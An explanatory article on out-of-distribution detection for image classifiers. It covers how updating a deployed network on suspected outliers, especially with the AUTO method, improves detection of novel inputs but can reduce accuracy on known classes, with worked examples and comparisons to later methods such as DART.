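# Updating a Deployed Image Classifier on Outliers: Better Detection of Novel Inputs and the Loss of Accuracy on Known Classes

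## What it means to update a classifier on unfamiliar images

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle, or five conditions of an apple leaf. Its developers train it on labelled examples of those classes. Once it is in use, people may send it pictures that belong to none of them, such as a selfie uploaded to a food classifier or a flower photographed by a farmer checking leaves for disease. The classifier still gives each of these pictures a label from its list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with flagging such pictures so that a person or another system can handle them.

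Developers can improve a classifier's flagging of unfamiliar images by training it further on pictures from outside its classes. This training alters the same network that tells the known classes apart, so accuracy on those classes can fall. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes in its definition of the task that detection should not harm classification of the known classes. Updated classifiers often fail to meet that standard, with some losing a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy and others losing ten points or more.

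### How a classifier arrives at a label

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks with two parts. A feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, which respond to things like fur, edges or wheels. A final layer then combines the features into one number per class, the logit. For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, write the logits as $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

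$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so the formula can't assign any probability to "none of these". Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a study of OOD detection on photographs of apple leaves, treats this as a structural cause of misplaced confidence. The formula does allow equal probabilities for every class, but an unfamiliar image seldom produces them, because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 receives 94% of the probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and obtained an average top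 probability of 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a related result for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so multiplying an input by an ever larger factor eventually moves it into a region where every logit changes linearly with that factor. The logit with the largest slope then outgrows the rest, and for almost any starting input, the probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded. The evidence that classifiers are overconfident on real photographs of unknown things is experimental.

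### New classes and new conditions

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classifier's classes and resembles the classifier's training images. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes. Images of known classes under unfamiliar conditions fall between the two. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of change. Semantic shift means that new classes appear, as when a classifier with no bicycle class is given an image of a bicycle. Covariate shift means that the classes stay the same but the images look different, as when a camera used by day is also used at night. A good classifier should flag the bicycle but keep labelling familiar objects in the dark.

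Sources differ on which images count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, counts a dog as OOD if its breed was missing from the training set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark for comparing detectors, expects a classifier to label even a blurry dog as a dog. Most research on detection follows this narrower usage. The wider usage is useful in high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a hospital may prefer a model that declines to classify anything unusual.

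OOD images also differ in how close they are to the known classes. Near OOD images come from classes similar in meaning to the known ones; *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives the example of a wolf shown to a classifier of dogs. Far OOD images come from classes remote in meaning. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the near OOD images in the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark are photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 other classes, and the far OOD images are pictures of digits, textures and scenery. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the benchmark, notes that its far sets differ from the ID images in visual style as well as in class. A detector can therefore do well on far OOD by reacting to style alone.

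### Three scores for unfamiliarity

A detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean "more like the known classes", the detector accepts images at or above the threshold and rejects the rest. Three scores recur in the work on updating, all computed from the classifier's ordinary outputs.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline, is simply the probability of the winning class:

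$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Entropy takes the whole set of probabilities into account and measures how widely they spread. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) uses it as a baseline in this form:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\log p_k(x)$$

The entropy $H(x)$ is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely. High entropy points to an OOD image, so the detector uses $-H(x)$ as its score. In practice, entropy and MSP tend to agree. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the prediction's distance from a uniform distribution, which is closely related to entropy, and its results tracked those of MSP.

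The energy score goes back to the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy, in its simplest setting, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Lower energy means an input looks more in-distribution, so the score is $-E(x)$. Unlike MSP, this score reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards because it depends only on the gaps between them. For example, logits of (9, 3, 2) and (5, −1, −2) give identical probabilities, with 99.7% for the leading class, but their negative energies are about 9.0 and 5.0. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

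### Measuring detection and accuracy

If a test has 100 ID images and 100 OOD images, and the classifier labels 90 of the ID images correctly, its ID accuracy is 90%. Researchers normally measure this accuracy before the detector rejects any images, and the OOD images don't affect it.

To measure detection, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 of the 100 ID images. If 30 of 100 OOD images also score above that threshold, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) is 30%. A lower FPR95 means better detection.

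AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The example contains 10,000 such pairs. The 95 accepted ID images all score higher than the 70 rejected OOD images, so 6,650 pairs are in the right order. The 5 rejected ID images all score lower than the 30 accepted OOD images, so 150 pairs are in the wrong order. The other 3,200 pairs could be in either order, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 66.5% to 98.5%, and two detectors with the same FPR95 can differ considerably in AUROC.

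Published false positive rates depend on whether OOD or ID images count as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Results also depend heavily on the images. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01% by replacing MSP with energy, without any retraining. When Shah made the same replacement on the apple-leaf classifier, with flowers as near OOD, AUROC went from 0.415 to 0.404, both worse than guessing. Near OOD can be harder or easier to detect than far OOD, depending on the dataset. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* results for MSP, near OOD is harder on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes (AUROC of 76.02%, versus 85.23% for far OOD), but easier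 on CIFAR-100 (80.27% versus 77.76%).

### Two ways to lose a known image

An update can damage the handling of an ID image in two ways. It can change the predicted class, for example from "dog" to "cat", or it can leave the label correct but cause the detector to reject the image. Suppose the detector rejects any image with an MSP below 0.70, and an update lowers the probability of "dog" for a photograph of a dog from 0.95 to 0.55, with 0.30 now on "cat". The classifier still predicts "dog", so the photograph counts as correct, but the user never receives the label because the detector rejects the image.

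Ordinary ID accuracy depends only on the predicted classes, not on whether images are rejected. If two of the five rejected ID images in the example above have correct labels, the user receives 88 correct labels. If an update keeps all 90 correct labels but leaves 20 ID images below the old threshold, 15 of them correctly labelled, the user receives only 75 correct labels, although ID accuracy is still 90%.

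FPR95 does not directly show this loss either, because the evaluator resets the threshold after the update so that 95% of ID images pass again. An operator who keeps the old threshold gets a different result. The difference may be large, because Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe in *AUTO*, a method for updating a model during use, that confidence falls on all images as the model trains on outliers.

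Covariate shift makes a classifier more likely to reject images of known classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors respond so strongly to changes in image style that they easily mistake altered images of known classes for OOD ones. A test that uses only clean ID images will miss this. Most studies still report accuracy and detection separately, though a few scores combine the two.

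### Forgetting and trade-off

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the more drastic way for a network to lose an old skill. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts their experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, in either order, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that add two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

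The network loses the old sums because it stores all its sums in the same weights. Training on the new sums changes those weights until the new answers are correct, and nothing in the training preserves the old answers. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) confirms that it persists in modern deep networks. A network that scores zero on the old sums may still retain some trace of them. French cites later work in which some networks that failed on all the old items relearned them very quickly, though others did not recover so easily.

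Updating on outliers invites the same accident. An outlier is an image that the training procedure treats as OOD, whether or not it truly is. The usual outlier loss penalises confident predictions on it by measuring the distance from a flat prediction:

$$L_{\text{out}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

With ten classes, the penalty is 2.30 for a flat prediction, which is the minimum, and 4.15 for a prediction with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. (Some papers write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which differs only by the constant $\log K$.) A network that gave a flat output for every image, including dogs, would minimize this penalty, so if the update contains only outliers, nothing in the objective preserves accuracy on the known classes.

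The standard remedy is joint training, in which each update draws on labelled ID images as well as outliers:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{out}}(x'), \qquad L_{\text{class}}(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class of the ID image $x$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Outlier Exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier on labelled images and collected outliers, has this form. Other methods change only the second term. Liu and colleagues, for example, add a penalty when an ID image's energy is too high or an outlier's energy is too low.

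Joint training addresses forgetting because every step includes the old task, but only to the extent that the ID images represent that task, and a handful may not. Even with plentiful ID data, the outlier loss and the classification loss can conflict. For an outlier, the slope of the outlier loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, so a training step lowers every logit whose class has more than its equal share of probability. When the outlier is a wolf that the classifier calls a dog, the step lowers the "dog" logit through features that real dogs share. On the next dog image, the classification loss pushes that logit back up. A picture of gravel would probably cause less conflict, because it has few features in common with any class.

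Experiments with both kinds of data show accuracy losses of very different sizes. Shah trained on leaf images and outliers together. Energy-based fine-tuning lowered FPR95 on flowers from 100% to 21.2%, while balanced accuracy, the mean of the five per-class accuracies, fell from 0.934 to 0.923. Outlier Exposure kept accuracy at 0.936 but still let through 84.7% of the flowers. Yang, Liang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-100, starting from a network with 77.51% ID accuracy and an FPR95 of 83.53%. POEM lowered FPR95 to 19.78%, but accuracy fell to 69.49%. DOE lowered FPR95 to 32.43% and kept accuracy at 76.95%.

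The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in detection is not fixed. A loss that remains after joint training is evidence of a trade-off under a given method, weight and choice of outliers, but it does not prove that no network could do both jobs. A small loss may not even be evidence of a trade-off, because it may fall within the variation between runs. In the *OpenOOD v1.5* results, Outlier Exposure has 76.84% ID accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 77.25% for standard training. That difference is 0.41 points, and the standard deviation across the three Outlier Exposure runs is 0.42 points.

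### Where the outliers come from

Developers can collect outliers in advance. Shah used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which were chosen because they fool classifiers. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset scraped from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. Hein and colleagues trained on artificial noise instead of photographs. Developers can check that none of the images in a collected set belong to a known class, but the images may look nothing like those the classifier later receives.

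Stored deployment data come closer to the real conditions. Any classifier in use accumulates unlabelled images at almost no cost, and researchers call these wild data. They are a mixture,

$$P_{\text{wild}} = \kappa\, P_{\text{ID}} + (1-\kappa)\, P_{\text{OOD}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of ID images, usually unknown. Treating the entire store as outliers would train the classifier to be unsure about its own classes, so a method has to allow for the ID part. It can at least do this offline, with the labelled training images at hand and time to check the result before release.

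The third source is the live stream. The system scores each image as it arrives, treats it as an outlier if the score is low enough, and updates the network immediately. The outliers therefore come from the same conditions the classifier faces, even when those conditions change from week to week. But the scores come from the network being updated, and a known object in poor light can score as low as an unknown one. Each such mistake trains the network against recognising a class it is supposed to know.

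## AUTO: updating on each suspected outlier as it arrives

AUTO, which Yang, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a classifier on the live stream. When an arriving image looks unfamiliar, the network takes a small training step that makes it less confident about that image. They measured what each part of the method contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that switches parts off. They used a ResNet-34, a common 34-layer network, trained on CIFAR-100. Each test stream mixed CIFAR-100 test images with images from one OOD set. The figures below are averages over six such sets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and four collections of scenes (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN).

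| Losses used in each update | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified network) | 77.51% | 83.53% |
| Stored ID images only | 77.50% | 79.89% |
| Outlier loss only | 65.92% | 60.26% |
| Outlier loss and stored ID images | 77.55% | 12.54% |
| Both, plus a consistency loss (full AUTO) | 77.90% | 11.85% |

Training only on suspected outliers lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. Adding one stored image per known class to each update restored all of it, so on this network the drop came from forgetting, not from a lasting conflict between detecting outliers and classifying known images. The stored images also greatly improved detection when combined with the outlier loss. The outlier loss alone lowered FPR95 by 23 points and the stored images alone by 4, but together they lowered it by 71.

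The first and last rows use different detection scores, MSP for the unmodified network and energy for full AUTO. This difference explains little of the improvement, because the unmodified network has an FPR95 of 82.65% with energy, and full AUTO has 13.29% with MSP.

### Why training on outliers alone erases known classes

The mechanism is easiest to see in a network that updates only its final layer. Write $h(x)$ for the features of an image and $w_k$ for the weights of class $k$, so that the logit is $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x)$. Since the slope of the outlier loss on logit $k$ is $p_k(x') - 1/K$ for an outlier $x'$, its slope with respect to $w_k$ is that number times $h(x')$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights the opposite way. For a known image $x$, logit $k$ then changes by

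$$\Delta f_k(x) = -\eta\,\Big(p_k(x') - \tfrac{1}{K}\Big)\; h(x)\cdot h(x').$$

The bracket depends only on the outlier. The known image enters through the product $h(x)\cdot h(x')$, which measures how much the two images' features overlap. The step doesn't change the known image's logits if the images share no features, and changes them nearly as much as the outlier's if they share many. In a ResNet, the features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the product can't be negative either. A step on an outlier that the network mistakes for a dog can therefore never raise the "dog" logit of real dogs.

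Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The slopes of the outlier loss are then (0.57, −0.26, −0.30). Suppose also that a known image from class 1 has logits (2.0, 1.5, 0), that its feature vector and the outlier's both have length 1, and that their overlap is 0.8. An update on the outlier with a step size of 1 changes the known image's logits by −0.8 times the slopes, or about (−0.45, +0.21, +0.24). The logits become (1.55, 1.71, 0.24), so the classifier now mislabels the image as class 2.

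If the same update also includes the known image, its classification loss has slopes of $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the others, here (−0.43, 0.35, 0.08). Since the image overlaps fully with itself, its part of the step adds (+0.43, −0.35, −0.08) to its logits. After the combined update, the logits are about (1.97, 1.36, 0.16), and the label stays correct.

| | Logits of the known image | Top probability, known image | Top probability, outlier |
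|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (2.00, 1.50, 0.00) | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| After a step on the outlier only | (1.55, 1.71, 0.24) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| After a step on both images | (1.97, 1.36, 0.16) | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Not every known image suffers. Sekeh and Zhang (2026), in *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, work out the conflict for a network that trains only its last layer and raises the energy of outliers. To first order, a step on the outlier raises the known image's classification loss in proportion to

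$$\big(e_y - p(x)\big)\cdot p(x')\;\times\; h(x)\cdot h(x'),$$

where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The same expression holds for AUTO's outlier loss, because the entries of $e_y - p(x)$ add up to zero and subtracting $1/K$ from every outlier probability makes no difference. In the example its value is 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.29, so the two images conflict. If the network had taken the outlier for class 2 instead, with probabilities (0.07, 0.90, 0.03), the value would be about −0.23. The step would then lower the rival class and widen the known image's lead. A wolf that the network calls a dog may thus help a photograph of a cat that the network had almost called a dog.

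AUTO itself trains a deeper part of the network, where the features change too. The same principle applies, but the relevant overlap is between the two images' gradients, meaning the directions in which each image would move the trainable weights.

### Why the stored images also improve detection

Lowering confidence on outliers helps detection only if confidence on known images falls less. In the worked example, the classifier starts out 0.33 more confident on the outlier than on the known image. A step on the outlier alone lowers both confidences and narrows the gap only to 0.31. A step on both images lowers confidence on the outlier by less, from 0.90 to 0.87, but slightly raises confidence on the known image, so the gap narrows to 0.28. This is consistent with the ablation, where using the outlier loss alone left FPR95 at 60.26%.

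Training on the stored images alone barely changes the network because it already fits them. For an image with 99.8% probability on the correct class, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is only −0.002. If outlier steps push the probability down to 70%, the slope grows to −0.3. The stored images therefore have little effect until the outlier steps start to lower these probabilities, and they counteract the drop more strongly as it grows.

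### How AUTO handles an arriving image

AUTO treats an image as in-distribution if its MSP is above an upper threshold and as an outlier if its MSP is below a lower threshold. The network still labels images in between but does not update on them.

The starting thresholds come from the network's confidence on its own training images, which on CIFAR-100 has a mean of 0.9977 and a standard deviation of 0.0111. For ResNets and WideResNets, Yang, Liang and colleagues set the upper threshold at the mean and the lower one three standard deviations below it, at about 0.964. This is strict because networks are usually more confident on images they have trained on than on new ones. A new photograph of a known object would count as an outlier if the network classified it with a confidence of 0.95. AUTO moves the lower threshold during use because the updates lower confidence on all images, so a fixed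 threshold would flag more and more known ones as outliers.

The starting values seem to matter little on CIFAR-100. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from 100 training images instead of all 50,000 raised FPR95 on Places365 from 46.27% to 47.03% and left accuracy at about 77.6%. A vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) was far more sensitive on ImageNet. Its FPR95 on textures was 27.71% with the lower threshold at the mean, but 53.14% with the setting that Yang, Liang and colleagues used for ResNets.

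An image that AUTO treats as in-distribution goes into a memory bank that holds one image per class, or 100 images for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The bank starts with training images, and each accepted image replaces the stored image of the class the network predicts for it. After a while, many of the bank's labels are therefore the network's own predictions.

An image that counts as an outlier triggers an update. With $x_c$ as the stored image for class $c$, the loss is

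$$L = L_{\text{out}}(x') + \sum_{c=1}^{K} L_{\text{class}}(x_c, c) + 0.1\, L_{\text{SC}}(x').$$

The last term is the consistency loss, which compares the current network with a frozen copy of the original. If both predict the same class for the suspected outlier, the term is zero. If the current network now predicts class $a$ and the original predicted class $b$, it is

$$L_{\text{SC}}(x') = p_a(x') - p_b(x') + 0.2,$$

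with both probabilities from the current network. Reducing this loss raises the original class relative to the new one (the constant 0.2 does not alter the gradient).

The consistency loss is meant for known images that the filter wrongly flags as outliers. Suppose a photograph of a dog triggers an update, and the network's probabilities drift to 0.35 for "cat" and 0.33 for "dog". The outlier loss favours equal probabilities for all classes, while the consistency loss favours "dog" over "cat". A nearly flat prediction with "dog" slightly ahead almost satisfies both. The detector would probably still reject the photograph, so the user may never see some of the correct ID predictions that the consistency loss preserves.

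The term improved accuracy by a modest 0.35 points and FPR95 by 0.69 points. A larger weight weakened the influence of the stored images and harmed both tasks. Gradually reducing the weight during the stream improved FPR95 to 10.92%, with accuracy at 77.83%.

AUTO takes two training steps for each suspected outlier. With textures as the OOD set, one step gave an FPR95 of 22.52%, two gave 19.11% and five gave 19.22%, so steps beyond the second mostly add time.

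### Which layers to update

A ResNet-34 has four blocks of layers between its input stage and its final layer. Yang, Liang and colleagues tried updating each part separately, again on CIFAR-100. Processing times are relative to that of the unmodified network, which takes about 5 milliseconds per image.

| Part updated | ID accuracy | FPR95 | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.51% | 83.53% | 1× |
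| Block 1 | 78.27% | 77.72% | 1.8× |
| Block 2 | 77.47% | 79.59% | 2.3× |
| Block 3 | 75.38% | 35.18% | 2.9× |
| Block 4 (used in AUTO) | 77.90% | 11.85% | 3.4× |
| Batch normalisation layers | 77.32% | 20.21% | 3.1× |
| Final layer | 78.02% | 80.01% | 1.5× |
| Everything | 64.57% | 35.46% | 11.2× |

Updating only the final layer preserves accuracy but barely improves detection. The final layer can only reweight the features it receives, so it can do little to separate an outlier from a known image with similar features. Updating the last block can change the features themselves and so move outliers away from the known classes. Updating the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals throughout the network and contain few weights, also gave much better detection with almost no loss of accuracy.

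Updating all the layers cut accuracy to 64.57%, slightly lower than training the last block on outliers without any stored images. Including known images in every update was not enough to prevent a severe loss of accuracy. The number of trainable weights can't be the whole reason, because the last block contains well over half of a ResNet-34's weights and updating it with stored images did no harm. All the later layers depend on the output of the early ones, so changing the early layers can affect every class in many ways. One stored image per class probably reveals only a little of the damage, since the network can still classify the stored image of a dog correctly while misclassifying other dogs.

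Updating only the last block gave both better detection and higher accuracy than updating every layer, so this choice involved no tradeoff between the two.

### Accuracy on other networks and datasets

Accuracy recovered fully with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, but not with every network tested. Yang, Liang and colleagues also tested a WideResNet-40-2, which has more layers than ResNet-34 but far fewer weights, and two networks trained on ImageNet.

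| Dataset and network | ID accuracy before | ID accuracy after | FPR95 before (MSP) | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 94.87% | 94.98% | 46.49% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.53% | 93.33% | 52.00% | 9.45% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 77.51% | 77.90% | 83.53% | 11.85% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 75.84% | 73.71% | 79.15% | 17.55% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 73.38% | 64.74% | 13.47% |
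| ImageNet, vision transformer | 78.01% | 79.45% | 62.59% | 19.54% |

Detection improved greatly in all six cases, but accuracy fell in three. The largest fall was 2.74 points, on ImageNet with ResNet-50, or 1,370 more wrong labels on the 50,000 test images. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, Yang, Liang and colleagues report a loss of 1.13 points in their text, but the figures in their table differ by 2.13. They consider losses of this size acceptable and safe for deployment. Whether they are depends on how the classifier is used, since many classifiers receive far more images of known objects than of unknown ones.

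Accuracy differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, reported accuracy after the updates was 77.90% with the energy score, 77.87% with the largest logit, and 77.16% with MSP. The choice of score changed accuracy by up to 0.74 points, more than the 0.39 points by which full AUTO exceeded the unmodified network.

The results behind these averages also differ widely between OOD sets. After the updates, the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 0.96% of house numbers but 46.27% of the Places365 photographs. Places365 includes photographs of forests, mountains, castles and bridges, which are all CIFAR-100 classes. Some of its "outliers" therefore arguably show known classes, and training on them may well harm the classifier. With MSP as the score, accuracy in the Places365 stream was 76.24%, lower than the six-set average of 77.16%.

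The WideResNet and the ResNet-50 may have lost accuracy because of a conflict between detection and classification, too small a memory bank, or known images that the filter mistook for outliers. One experiment suggests that the bank matters. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34 and MSP, Yang, Liang and colleagues replaced the changing bank with a fixed one built from known class examples. In a stream with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, accuracy was 78.27% with the fixed bank and 77.16% with the changing one, and detection was almost the same. They kept the changing bank because a deployed system may not have enough ID data to build a fixed one. They did not report this comparison for the networks that lost the most accuracy, so the cause of those losses is still unknown.

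AUTO also lowered the accuracy of networks that had trained on outliers before deployment. With Places365 as the OOD set, adding AUTO to a network trained with Outlier Exposure lowered FPR95 from 63.36% to 51.02% and accuracy from 76.84% to 75.67%. AUTO on an ordinary network had almost as low an FPR95 (52.35%) and slightly higher accuracy (76.24%). Adding AUTO after WOODS, a baseline that trains on unlabelled deployment data, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

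### Wrongly filtered images and changing streams

Besides misclassifying known images as outliers, the filter can accept an OOD image as known. The memory bank then stores that image under a false label, and the network trains on that label at every update until another image replaces the stored one.

These errors become more common as the share of ID images in the stream grows. Suppose the filter flags 80% of true outliers and 20% of ID images. If the stream has equal numbers of each, one in five flagged images is ID. If 90% of the stream is ID, the filter flags 18 ID images and 8 true outliers in every hundred arrivals, so more than two thirds of the flagged images are ID.

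Yang, Liang and colleagues varied the mixture on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34 and measured FPR95.

| Share of ID images | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| No updating (50% ID) | 78.55% | 81.50% |
| 90% | 44.86% | 77.80% |
| 70% | 23.05% | 52.87% |
| 50% | 19.11% | 47.54% |
| 30% | 16.49% | 46.34% |
| 10% | 23.50% | 42.12% |

When 90% of the images were ID, AUTO detected Places365 images barely better than the unmodified network did. It had fewer outliers to learn from, and a larger share of the images it flagged were probably ID. Detection of textures worsened when only 10% of the images were ID, and Yang, Liang and colleagues say that too many OOD images can contaminate the memory bank. Real streams may also vary from hour to hour. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) notes that in extreme cases a whole batch may be OOD.

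The results for streams with few outliers are not fully consistent. In the comparison of memory banks, Yang, Liang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 13.14% over the six OOD sets with 90% ID images. But the two values in the table above, 44.86% and 77.80%, would put that average above 20% even if the other four were zero. Either some other setting differed between the experiments or one set of figures is wrong. Relying on the better result would be unwise for a system that seldom meets an unknown object.

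AUTO worked fairly well when the source of the outliers changed. In one test, a CIFAR-100 network was given outliers from resized LSUN scenes and then from Places365. Its FPR95 was 0.74% on LSUN and 51.75% on Places365, and its accuracy stayed between 77.4% and 78.1%. A network given Places365 outliers from the start had an FPR95 of 52.35%, so the earlier updates on LSUN made little difference. WOODS, which had trained on LSUN before deployment, had an FPR95 of 75.87% on Places365.

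AUTO detected outliers less well when they came from two sources at once. FPR95 was 42.16% with house numbers and Places365 mixed, compared with an average of about 24% when they were tested separately. Accuracy was 77.94%, nearly the same as the unmodified network's 78.05% in that test.

AUTO failed worst when the known images changed in appearance. CIFAR-100-C contains CIFAR-100 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and the unmodified network labelled only 20.49% of them correctly. When these images arrived together with Places365 photographs, AUTO's FPR95 was 100% and its AUROC was 3.20%, so it ranked the Places365 photograph as more familiar than the corrupted CIFAR-100 image in about 97% of pairs. The filter had presumably flagged the corrupted images because the network's predictions on them had low confidence, and each update then lowered that confidence further.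 Accuracy, which was already low, fell only slightly, to 19.91%.

In a separate test that supports this explanation, Yang, Liang and colleagues found that AUTO could tell corrupted CIFAR-100 images from clean ones with an FPR95 of 5.61%. They conclude that methods like AUTO should not be made to treat such corrupted images as known. However, a camera that has to work in both fog and sunshine can't avoid the problem, because fog also changes how known objects look.

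An update that raises confidence has the opposite weakness. Tent, a test-time adaptation method, trains the network to make more confident predictions on whatever images arrive. In the same experiments, it raised accuracy on the corrupted images from 20.49% to 59.45%. When the known images were clean and the stream also contained Places365 photographs, it lowered accuracy from 77.51% to 67.01%, because it also trained the network to assign the outliers to known classes with more confidence.

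### Later work on updating during use

Several later researchers consider changing the weights during use a risk in itself. *OODD* (2025), a detector that stores features of suspected outliers, avoids such changes because they can cause forgetting, make detection unstable and harm ID classification. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, add that the updates take time and can reduce ID accuracy when the stream changes. Both papers give these points as reasons for their designs, not as new measurements of AUTO's accuracy, but AUTO's own tables support some of the concern.

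The method of Lee and colleagues, DART, keeps the network frozen, so the labels it gives to known images cannot change. It tracks two points in feature space, one for images that look in-distribution and one for images that look OOD. In the first batch it separates the two groups by MSP and averages the features of each. It then scores each later image by its distances to the two points,

$$S(x) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{ID}}(x)}{d_{\text{ID}}(x) + d_{\text{OOD}}(x)},$$

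and moves the points gradually as new batches arrive. Since both points can follow a change in weather or lighting, DART can keep separating the groups when all images look different. With ImageNet images as ID, textures as OOD and both corrupted, it improved AUROC by 15.32 points and FPR95 by 49.15 points over established detectors.

DART still relies on its own predictions about which images are OOD, and its ID and OOD points can get swapped. Later updates then keep them swapped. Lee and colleagues therefore check at regular intervals whether the supposed ID point is much farther than the OOD point from the images currently classified with confidence, and swap the two if so. AUTO has no comparable check for the kind of reversal it showed on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. DART's main tests used batches with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so they provide little evidence about streams with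 few outliers.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied that case for detectors that keep a bank of features from suspected outliers. If a known image enters the bank, similar known images look more like outliers, and more of them enter. Let $\rho$ be the share of the bank that consists of known images. Balachandran measured the chance that the next admitted image is also a known one and found that it follows a straight line, $a + b\rho$. The share settles where $\rho = a + b\rho$, which gives

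$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

The measured slope $b$ was about 0.95. At that slope, if 4% of admissions to a clean bank were wrong, the bank would settle at 0.04/(1 − 0.95), or 80% known images. When outliers made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, the bank reached 90% known images within a few batches, and detection worsened in all 96 combinations of encoder and data that Balachandran tested. Over bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points.

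These detectors do not change the classifier's weights, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about ID accuracy. But AUTO has a similar loop. Its filter selects images using the current network's confidence, and updating on those images changes that confidence. The moving threshold, the stored images and the consistency loss may all weaken the loop, but the filter still depends on the updates.

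Balachandran judges each candidate against a frozen reserve of earlier images, so a wrong admission cannot make later ones more likely. In the main tests, this kept the share of known images in the bank below about 11%. An equivalent change to AUTO would let the frozen copy of the original network decide which images count as outliers. That filter would be stable but would never improve, and on CIFAR-100 the original network accepts 83.53% of OOD images at the usual threshold. Balachandran's safeguarded detector has a similar limitation, since it ranks images exactly as well as the frozen detector.

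Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023) also change the network. In *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, they prepare a detector in advance to adapt quickly when both the known images and the outliers change. They varied the weight of a penalty that governs the network's uncertainty. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.02 improved detection, lowering FPR95 from 11.91% to 10.32%, but reduced accuracy from 35.61% to 33.73%. At 0.10, FPR95 rose to 99.99% and accuracy fell to 28.51%, so a heavier penalty does not reliably improve detection.

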